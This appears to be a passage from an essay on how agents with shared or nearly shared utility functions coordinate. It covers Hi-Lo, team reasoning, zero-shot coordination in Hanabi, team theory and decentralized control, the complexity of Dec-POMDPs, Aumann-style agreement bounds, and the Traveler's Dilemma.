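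The models were also bad at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models that saw one another's answers and explanations on a very hard exam rated themselves much more similar than the answers alone would suggest. An agent that cooperates on such weak evidence is easy to exploit, because anyone who can fake a high score can get it to cooperate and then defect against it.

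## Choosing the same plan when all payoffs are shared

Suppose two agents have the same utility function, both know this, and neither knows anything the other doesn't. They still have to coordinate their actions. Their best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that changes only its own action can't increase their shared utility.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits the point that the best joint plan is an equilibrium to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed team theory, the branch of economics that studies groups with a common goal. But worse plans can be equilibria too, and in those no agent can raise the shared payoff by changing only its own action.

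### The Hi-Lo game

The simplest example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each pick Hi or Lo without talking, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Other picks Hi | Other picks Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick Hi** | 2 | 0 |
| **You pick Lo** | 0 | 1 |

Both picking Hi is an equilibrium, and so is both picking Lo, because a player who switches alone from Lo to Hi gets 0 instead of 1. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, note a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If one player picks Hi with probability p, the other's average payoff is 2p from picking Hi and 1 − p from picking Lo. These are equal when p = 1/3, so if both players pick Hi with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing alone. They both pick Hi 1/9 of the time and both pick Lo 4/9 of the time, for an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get if both always picked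 Lo.

Almost everyone who plays this game picks Hi, but it is hard to explain why they should. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the usual reasoning is circular. You should pick Hi if you expect the other player to. They should pick Hi if they expect you to, which depends on what you expect of them. This reasoning doesn't rule out both players picking Lo because each correctly expects the other to.

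Making the players in Hi-Lo care more about each other doesn't help them choose the same plan. Suppose each maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs. The payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of them equals the original payoff and the game is unchanged. This is a problem for the proposal in AI safety, because a shared utility function works by changing what agents want, and these players already want the same thing.

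Hi is the better choice whenever the other player is more than 1/3 likely to pick it. One argument for Hi is that a player with no idea what the other will do should treat Hi and Lo as equally likely, which makes Hi worth 1 and Lo worth 1/2. Gold and Colman call this argument fallacious. If it were sound, the other player could follow it too and would certainly pick Hi, so the two choices would not be equally likely. The objection is right about perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational, but a player who only wants practical advice can set it aside, because even a rough guess about the other player will usually show whether the chance of Hi is above 1/3.

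If the players can talk, a shared goal helps them believe each other. In the Stag Hunt, where the two players' payoffs can differ, hunters can catch a stag together or chase hares separately. In the version used by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Aumann argued that a hunter learns nothing from the other's promise to hunt the stag. Even a hunter who plans to chase hares would make that promise, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts the stag.

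Now suppose both hunters maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is 18 if both hunt the stag, 14 if both chase hares and 8 if they split up. Both chasing hares is still an equilibrium. But a hunter who planned to chase hares would now want the other to do the same, and so would have no reason to promise to hunt the stag. This makes the promise believable, so a single message is enough to get both hunters to hunt the stag.

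### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a theory called team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does its own part. Players in Hi-Lo then don't have to start by predicting each other. The best combination is for both to pick Hi, so each picks Hi. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden trace forms of the idea back to David Hodgson in 1967 and Donald Regan in 1980. Gold and Colman stress that the theory changes who makes the decision, from each player to the pair, as well as the decision's goal.

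Critics ask why a rational player should think as part of a "we", and the theory's supporters disagree about the answer. Bacharach thought that people simply come to see a situation this way, much as they may see either a goblet or two faces in the well-known drawing. Sugden thinks that people can choose to reason as a team but that rationality doesn't require it. He also thinks they need some assurance that the others will do the same. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that reason can recommend acting as a team when this serves your own goals better. Gold and Colman object that Hurley gives no reason to put the individual's goals ahead of the group's when deciding whether the individual or the group should act.

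This dispute is serious in the prisoner's dilemma, where the group's best outcome requires each player to pass up a private gain. It matters much less when the players share a utility function, because the individual and the group rank every outcome the same way.

A team reasoner still needs some assurance about the other player. Suppose the other player reasons as a team member with probability q and otherwise picks Lo. Hi then has an expected payoff of 2q and Lo has one of 1 − q, so a player who wants the best result for the team should pick Hi only if q is above 1/3. The player now has to know how the other reasons, rather than what it will pick. This is often easier, since an agent's way of reasoning can be known in advance and applies to many games. But the theory doesn't always give the best answer, even when both players accept it. In Sugden's later version, both picking Lo can count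 as a solution, because it is better for each than the 0 they could guarantee alone.

A designer who builds both agents can avoid most of this by programming each one to work out the best joint plan and carry out its part. The designer doesn't have to settle whether doing so is rational. Copies that decide for themselves still face the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice will pick Hi, since it expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo. An agent that follows causal decision theory will pick Lo if it is somehow convinced that its copy will.

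### When several plans are equally good

Team reasoning can favour a plan that looks worse. Karpus and Gold describe an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which two people each chose one of four options. Matching on any of three options paid each person 10, matching on the fourth paid each person 9, and failing to match paid nothing. The participants could tell the options apart only by their payoffs.

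If both players aim for a 10, each must pick one of three identical options, so they have a 1/3 chance of matching and an expected payoff of 3⅓. If both choose the only 9, they are certain to get 9. A team reasoner should therefore choose the 9. A player who assumes that the other picks at random among all four options should choose a 10, which yields 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the 9.

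Bardsley and colleagues ran such games in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants in Amsterdam seemed to use team reasoning, while those in Nottingham tended to choose as if their partner were picking at random. The experimenters suspected that other tasks in the same session had influenced the participants. The Amsterdam tasks included picking the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites. If so, two people with identical payoffs could fail to make matching choices because of tasks they had done a few minutes earlier.

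Without the fourth option, team reasoning implies only that "we" should match on one of the three options, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer any one of them. Drivers have the same problem in choosing a side of the road, and they solve it by convention. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the standard philosophical account. Roughly, a convention is a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although another would have worked as well if everyone had followed it instead.

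People can sometimes coordinate without an existing convention by choosing whatever stands out, and the economist Thomas Schelling showed that they are very good at this. Gold and Colman answer that this may explain what people do, but that the fact that an option stands out gives a player a reason to choose it only if the others will choose it too.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier brought conventions into AI planning in the 1990s. For example, a designer can put the agents and their actions in a fixed order and have every agent choose whichever of the best joint plans comes first. This takes almost no effort, but all the agents must have the same order. Agents that meet repeatedly can also form a convention themselves by choosing at random until they match and then repeating that choice. Two agents with three equally good options need three rounds on average.

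Copies have an extra difficulty when the best plan requires them to do different things. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one waiting to go home and the other to go to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both taxis run the same program in the same situation without randomizing, they will always serve the same group. Taxis with identical programs and no way to tell themselves apart can do no better than toss separate coins, which gives them 1.5 on average.

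Tossing coins is an equilibrium here, and Emmons and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose some players in a common-payoff game are interchangeable and must use the same strategy. If no small change that they all make together improves the payoff, then no player can improve it by changing alone, however large the change. Otherwise, there would be some action that one player could gain by switching to. If all the interchangeable players shifted a tiny probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one of them switched would be roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more did would be roughly proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The gain from one switch would therefore outweigh any harm from several, and the small joint change would improve the payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

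So retraining one member of such a team will not help, even when a much better plan exists, because at least two members have to change. Such a team can also be fragile. If one taxi starts to favour the workplace even slightly, the other does better by always driving people home. In randomly generated common-payoff games with two to five players, the best strategy Emmons and colleagues found for identical players involved some randomness in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. Outside certain special cases, players in these games can do better by making different small changes at the same time.

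Identical agents should sometimes not try for the best plan. In another of their examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If every robot picks b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one picks b about 39% of the time, so the robots do much better by all choosing a.

### Hanson and Dai on shared values

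Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that software copies of human brains would face evolutionary pressure to form superorganisms, groups whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that many things besides values affect coordination and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai was puzzled and asked Hanson what the other things were, since most real-world coordination costs seemed to Dai to come from differences in values.

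Taken literally, Hanson's remark is correct, since two players in Hi-Lo have the same values and can still be stuck on Lo. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* claims that a firm of loyal AIs would avoid bad equilibria, but this is true only of equilibria that come from conflicting interests, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

In such a firm, though, the remaining problems look easy to fix. The chief executive can tell the AIs which plan to follow, and they have no reason to mislead one another about what they intend to do. The firm would only have to choose the right plan, but this gets harder as the firm grows. Ten agents with ten possible actions each already have ten billion joint plans. Even in the small games that Emmons and colleagues studied, a single run of a search method found the best known solution as little as 24% of the time, although the best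 of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

Hanson's argument is stronger when agents come from different makers and have had no chance to agree on a plan, because two such agents may want the same result and still follow incompatible conventions.

*Shulman On Superorgs* also makes the broader claim that creatures with shared values coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade already provide many of the gains with fewer resources, and that values may diverge as different parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. Hanson adds that winning species and organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. Hi-Lo doesn't support these arguments, which are about the resources that coordination takes. A common goal doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it can still improve the outcome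 a great deal, as it does when it raises two players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 each to 3 each.

### Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Machine learning researchers have measured how badly agents with a common goal can miscoordinate. They usually train a team by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what happens when such an agent meets a partner from a separate training run. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at the first attempt.

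The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited supply of hints about colour and number. Twelve networks trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. The rules and rewards were the same in both cases, but the networks had developed different conventions for hints. One network used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

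Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a game much like the one from Amsterdam and Nottingham. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which works perfectly with their training partner and usually fails with a stranger. Two strangers who each pick one of those nine at random match 1/9 of the time, for an average payoff of 0.11. Agents trained by other-play choose the lever that pays 0.9.

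Other-play exploits symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. Self-play looks for strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the expected score J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over randomly picked relabellings φ of this kind. During training, each agent therefore plays with a partner that may have, say, red and blue swapped, so a private code based on red stops working. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers have no shared labels to rely on and one uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

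Other-play raised the average score between separately trained Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether each card was playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

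The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widens the class of symmetries beyond simple relabelling and uses a computer to learn them. Hanabi agents trained with 11 learned symmetries scored an average of 23.59 with partners whose strategies had been transformed by the symmetries, though these partners came from the same training run.

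Separately trained agents in these experiments usually ran nearly the same code, but agents from independent companies would not. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 22 versions of other-play in a newer cooperative game, Yokai, varying the network design, the learning-rate schedule and other details. It then compares the 11 versions that played well with their own training partners. Agents from the same version but different training runs averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. This result is encouraging for designers who have agreed to use other-play, but it is only weak evidence about designers who use different methods, because every version used the same basic learning algorithm.

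Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that training an agent with a varied population of partners often doesn't prepare it well enough for new ones. Their method blocks off some of the situations that can arise in a game. This creates many altered versions of the game and exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report better results on several benchmarks, including with people.

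Agents that avoid private codes can still fail to coordinate when all the good plans are alike. If all ten levers give a reward of 1, other-play can do no better than a random choice, which succeeds 1/10 of the time. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents read what their partner is attending to during play and converge on the same choice, much as two people do when they meet in a narrow corridor. This works only if the agents have time to watch each other before committing.

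Language models may have made much of this easier. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write their strategies as computer programs and improve them using only feedback from self-play. These agents achieved the best results so far on Yokai and on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. Self-play alone had failed badly in Hanabi in 2020, so much of the improvement probably came from what the models already knew. Models trained on similar human writing may tend toward the same options, much as Schelling's subjects did.

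Chirra and colleagues also gave the agents conventions used by human Hanabi players, written in ordinary language. The agents then did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot they had not trained with. Hanabi players often agree on conventions beforehand without practising together, and AI agents from different companies could do the same if the companies published their agents' conventions.

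## Acting on different information toward one goal

A chief executive whose workers are all loyal copies could solve Hi-Lo by telling them all to pick Hi. A single instruction no longer works when the copies see different things, because the best action for one may depend on something only another has seen. The plan then has to tell each agent what to do for everything it might observe. The best such plan can be very hard to find, and agents who follow it may still do worse than agents who could pool what they know.

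### Team theory and the two-coin game

Team theory mainly studies how members of a team act on different information toward one goal. Marschak (1955) introduced it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step toward a theory of organisations. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) describes a team in which each member observes some information and chooses an action, and the actions together determine how well the team does. Member i observes yᵢ and takes the action γᵢ(yᵢ), where γᵢ is its rule. The team wants the rules that maximise the expected value of u(ω, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ)), where ω is the state of the world. Every member has the same u, but no member sees another's observation.

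Suppose two agents each privately see the result of their own fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and then pick 0 or 1. If both coins show 1, the agents succeed when their picks differ. In the other three cases, they succeed when their picks match. Success is worth 1 to each agent and failure is worth 0.

If both agents always pick 0, they succeed 3/4 of the time, and no plan does better. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first agent's picks when its coin shows 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second agent's. To succeed in the three cases where their picks must match, the agents need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁ and a₁ = b₀. All four picks are then the same, so the agents fail when both coins show 1, where their picks must differ. Random picks don't help, because a random plan only averages the results of fixed plans.

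The agents can always succeed if the first sends one message telling the second what its coin shows. The first then always picks 0, and the second picks 1 only if both coins show 1. The message is therefore worth sending if sending it takes less than 1/4 from their payoff. The shared payoff also makes the message believable, as it did for the stag hunters.

As in Hi-Lo, the agents can also get stuck on a poor plan that neither can improve alone. If both ignore their coins and pick at random, they succeed half the time. If only one agent changes how it picks, they still succeed half the time, because any pick has an even chance of matching a random one. Team theorists call such a plan person-by-person optimal.

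In some problems, this gap disappears. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) explains a theorem Radner proved for teams whose costs are smooth and convex, meaning that a compromise between two plans never has a higher cost than the average of the two. Under some technical conditions, a plan that no member can improve by a small change is the best plan for the team. The two-coin game is not convex. The agents succeed 3/4 of the time if both always pick 0 or both always pick 1, but only half the time if they compromise by each independently picking 0 or 1 with equal probability.

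### When an agent doesn't know what the others have done

*Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) describes a job with two steps and two workers, neither of whom knows whether the other has already acted. The team gets 4 if the workers do the steps in order, 1 if both do the first step, and 0 if the second step comes first. If both follow the same fixed rule, they get at most 1. If each independently does the first step with probability 2/3, they average 4/3. With a pair of coins that always land on opposite sides, they can do different steps and average 2, although half the time they still do them in the wrong order.

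Correlated coins help the workers act differently from each other, even though the coins carry no information about who goes first. They would not help in the two-coin game, where the agents can already follow different rules. Brandenburger and La Mura prove that ordinary random signals never help a team in problems of that kind, but that quantum signals sometimes do. In the two-coin game, which physicists call the CHSH game, agents that share entangled particles can succeed about 85% of the time without communicating.

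Marschak and Radner noticed that a team whose members can't communicate is formally equivalent to one person with a bad memory. So even if we count instances of one AI as a single agent, which is disputed, an instance that can't find out what another has seen is in the same position as a person who has forgotten it.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem that looks easy. A number starts out random, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first agent sees the number exactly and can shift it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second agent sees the shifted number blurred by random noise with standard deviation 1 and has to guess it, at a cost equal to the square of the error. The team wants to minimise the total. (In the original, the second agent pushes the number toward zero,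 which comes to the same thing.)

When one controller sees everything in a problem of this type, the best rules are linear, meaning each action is proportional to what the controller observes. Radner showed that linear rules are also best for a team whose members each act once, without affecting what the others see, if the random quantities follow bell curves and the objective is quadratic. It was natural to expect linear rules to be best here too.

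But with these numbers, the best linear rules have an average cost of about 0.96, while a much cruder rule has an average cost of about 0.40. Under the cruder rule, the first agent shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second agent then only has to tell 5 from −5, which it can almost always do despite the noise. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) notes that a two-point rule of this kind can outperform the best linear one.

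The crude rule works because the first agent's action also serves as a message. If the second agent could see the original number, the first would not need to shift it and the cost would be zero. AI agents that share a workspace may have a similar choice. One could put extra effort into leaving its work in a form the others can't misread, even if this does nothing else for the task.

Planners usually solve multi-step problems by working backward from the last step, a method called dynamic programming. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that the method does not apply here, because the second agent doesn't know what the first one saw. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) reported that after half a century researchers had exact equations only for person-by-person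 optimal rules, which may not be the best for the team.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Planning becomes harder still when agents act many times. Computer scientists model such problems as decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP has a set of states, and at each step every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine the team's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A plan tells each agent what to do after every possible history of its own observations.

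The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation and then one yes-or-no choice at each of ten steps, it can have 2,046 different histories of observations. Its plan must give a choice for each, so even one agent has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, a number with 616 digits.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any joint plan earns at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time (time that may double, for example, whenever the problem's description gets slightly longer). A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No algorithm can solve every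 case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), and the worst cases probably require doubly exponential time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of certain types can fill a large grid when only some types may lie next to each other. In the team problem, each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one correct tiling. For example, agents who see the same square must name the same tile.

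A single agent that saw both squares would only have to find two tiles that fit together, but separate agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid. Showing the agents two squares from a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes 40 steps, so a short problem can require them to agree on a tiling of over a million squares. The two-coin game is hard for the same reason, since each of its four cases is easy on its own but no plan succeeds in all of them.

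Finding the best plan for a single agent takes polynomial time if the agent sees the full state. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder but probably still easier than the problem for a team. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a probability for each possible state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that agents with different observations have no common summary of this kind. Bernstein and colleagues show that, with three or more agents, the team problem is just as hard even when the agents' observations together always reveal the full state.

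AI teams can still plan well, since the theorem is about finding the best plan, rather than a good one, in the hardest cases. In Hanabi, a problem of this type, networks trained by self-play came close to a perfect score with their training partners. Some special cases are also easier, such as assistance games, in which human and machine are both scored by the human's reward function and only the human knows it. The theorem does rule out a general method that quickly finds the best plan for every team, and this limit applies to a superintelligent planner too.

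The theorem also assumes that agents can't simply tell one another what they see. If they could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could plan as one agent. But messages take time. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box may do better to keep pushing than to keep exchanging messages.

### Agreeing about the facts

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing its evidence, and common knowledge means that both agents know the current probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

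Suppose the two agents with coins are asked how likely it is that both coins show 1. An agent that sees 0 answers 0, and an agent that sees 1 answers 1/2. If both answer 1/2, each can infer that the other saw 1, and both change their answer to 1.

Agents can agree on a probability without having pooled their information. Suppose two agents each see a different one of two fair coin tosses, and both are asked how likely it is that the coins match. Each answers 1/2 whatever they see, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, although together they know whether the coins match. Agents that share a goal and agree on the probabilities may therefore still need to tell each other what they saw.

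Aumann's theorem leaves open how much the agents must communicate before they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies this for N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state from 0 to 1. The agents may start with different priors and have different information about the state. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε, except with small probability δ.

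All the agents in this model use the same function for each objective, so they disagree only about which state they are in. Even agents that share their goals therefore incur these losses. To apply the model to disagreements about human values, we would have to treat what people value as one of the unknown facts.

Nayebi proves that in some cases the agents must exchange at least M N² log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor, whatever method they use. Nayebi calls this barrier intrinsic because it holds however the agents are trained and however intelligent they are, even if they are perfectly rational and honest, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without error. But this is a worst-case bound, so many real tasks may need less communication.

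With 5 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, roughly 400 characters of plain text. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous.

The factor N² is also open to doubt. An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) derives it by adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents, in a case where they have a common prior. But one message to a coordinator can help many pairs at once. A theorem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on which Nayebi relies elsewhere, implies that if agents with a common prior all communicate through one coordinator, the number of messages they need grows only in proportion to N, provided ε and δ are fixed and agreement is judged pair by pair. Nayebi's online summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, gives a different reason not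 to worry much about N², which is that the communication needed grows in proportion to N if the AIs only have to agree with us and not with one another. It treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental problem.

Nayebi also gives a procedure that always brings the agents to agreement. They first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, then adopt that prior and keep exchanging their expectations. This takes at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. For the same 5 objectives and 10 agents, with both tolerances at 0.01, the second term alone is more than 10¹⁷. The communication actually required could lie anywhere between 3,300 bits and this upper bound, so the two bounds give little idea of how long such a group would need.

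For one broad class of methods, in which no single message changes the agents' beliefs too sharply, Nayebi proves a higher minimum, on the order of M N²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits. D is the number of states, and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. D can be astronomical, so even a small difference in priors may require a huge number of bits, which is a problem for rival AIs that want to merge. Copies of one AI avoid this problem if their priors are identical, because ν is then zero and the Dν term disappears.

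### Whether faster communication is enough

AIs can exchange information far faster than people, and those who expect copies to behave as one agent rely heavily on this. For most plausible numbers, this speed is a good answer to the general lower bound on communication. By the formula, a million AIs with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 6.6 billion bits each, which a fast network connection can carry in under a second. A person who could convey ten bits per second would need about 45 minutes to agree with one AI on the same objectives.

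Faster communication helps little when the number of objectives grows exponentially. In Nayebi's extreme case, every state has a separate objective. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are about 10³⁰ states, and two AIs exchanging a million billion bits per second would need about a billion years. A connection a thousand times faster would let them handle only ten more features in the same time. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* makes the same point about linking human brains directly to AIs, which would increase bandwidth without reducing the number of bits required.

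But agents that share one utility function don't need a separate objective for every state. If they only have to agree on how good one plan is, M is 1. M grows if they must agree on many decisions separately, but they can often leave a decision to whichever agent knows most about it, and in the two-coin game a single bit was enough.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than bandwidth. Nayebi also considers agents that can't calculate their expectations exactly and must estimate them from random samples. For two such agents with a common prior and one objective, Nayebi's formula gives far more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with very loose tolerances. But this is an upper bound for one procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

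Nayebi's lower bound for sampling is more convincing. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a danger that occurs once in a billion cases, they will need about a billion random samples to notice the difference, and sending the results faster won't reduce that number. Nayebi recommends testing the dangerous situations directly instead of trying to cover every situation equally.

Some communication delays remain however good the technology is. Brandenburger and La Mura mention high-frequency trading, where computers in different cities must act before a message can travel between them. People may also choose to slow communication between AIs, as the company does in the happier ending of *AI 2027*. Each copy then has to act on less of what the others know.

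## Utility functions that are partly or almost the same

Training two agents to want the same thing, or having one learn the other's goals, will rarely make their utility functions exactly equal. Instead, each agent might put some weight on the other's payoff, or the two might assign almost the same utility to every outcome. The second case can do less to bring about cooperation than the first, although it sounds like the stronger condition.

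### Weight on the other player's payoff

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is better exactly when w is above 1/3, so it is the dominant strategy even for players who care almost three times as much about themselves as about each other.

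The threshold is 1/3 because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. In some prisoner's dilemmas, these amounts depend on what the other player does. If mutual defection gives each player 1.5 instead of 1, a player should still cooperate with a cooperator when w is above 1/3, but with a defector only when w is above 0.6. Two players with w = 1/2 would then each do what they expected the other to do.

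*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) turns this idea into a measure. It adds α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff, and defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. The level is the ratio of a player's gain from deviating from that outcome to the group's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 while the total falls from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2. This matches the threshold of 1/3, because a player who adds half the total to its own payoff gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other's a weight of 0.5, a third as much.

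As a group grows, the weight each player must put on the others' payoffs to make cooperation worthwhile can fall or rise. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 and every other player gains 3. With ten players, the others gain 27 in total, so a weight just over 1/27 is enough. Now suppose each dollar a player contributes is doubled and shared equally among the whole group. With four players, a contributor gets back 50 cents and the others receive $1.50 between them, so the weight must exceed 1/3. With a thousand players, the contributor gets back almost nothing and the others receive almost $2, so the threshold rises to nearly 1/2.

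Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which means that no weight below 1 on the other players' payoffs makes the best outcome an equilibrium. One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is a shared resource, such as a fishery, that becomes less valuable the more people take from it. If two users each take a share s, each gets s(1 − 2s). The total is highest when they take 1/4 each, but a user who takes slightly more gains noticeably while the total hardly changes. In this example, the equilibrium is still close to the best outcome. With a weight of w on the other's payoff, each user takes 1/(3 + w) in equilibrium. Selfish users (w = 0) get 89% of the highest possible total, and users with w = 1/2 get 98%.

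The measure also ignores bad equilibria, so Hi-Lo has a selfishness level of 0 even though its players can get stuck on Lo.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Conitzer and Oesterheld use a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to show that agents can have almost the same goal and still do very badly. Two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two choices. People care only about this overall quality. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 for each agent if they chose the same quality.

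If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves the other with 6. The other agent would then do better by dropping too, and the same incentive exists at every level.

| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops by 1 gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
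| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. Each agent can work out in advance that undercutting leads to 0, so neither has to see the other lower its choice first.

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 0 to 7, but the same thing can happen with a tiny bonus if the agents can choose quality more finely. An agent that undercuts a tie by a step d loses d in quality and gains half the bonus, so undercutting raises its utility whenever d is less than half the bonus. If the bonus is 0.02 and quality comes in steps of 0.001, each agent's utility is always within 0.02 of what people want. An agent still gains 0.009 each time it undercuts a tie, so the agents' utilities fall from 7.01 each to 0.01 each.

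The result is so bad because an agent's choice depends on the differences between the outcomes it can bring about, and these differences can be as small as the disagreement between the agents. Each step down makes people only slightly worse off, but over thousands of steps they lose everything. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each agent could also be perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people whose interests differ slightly.

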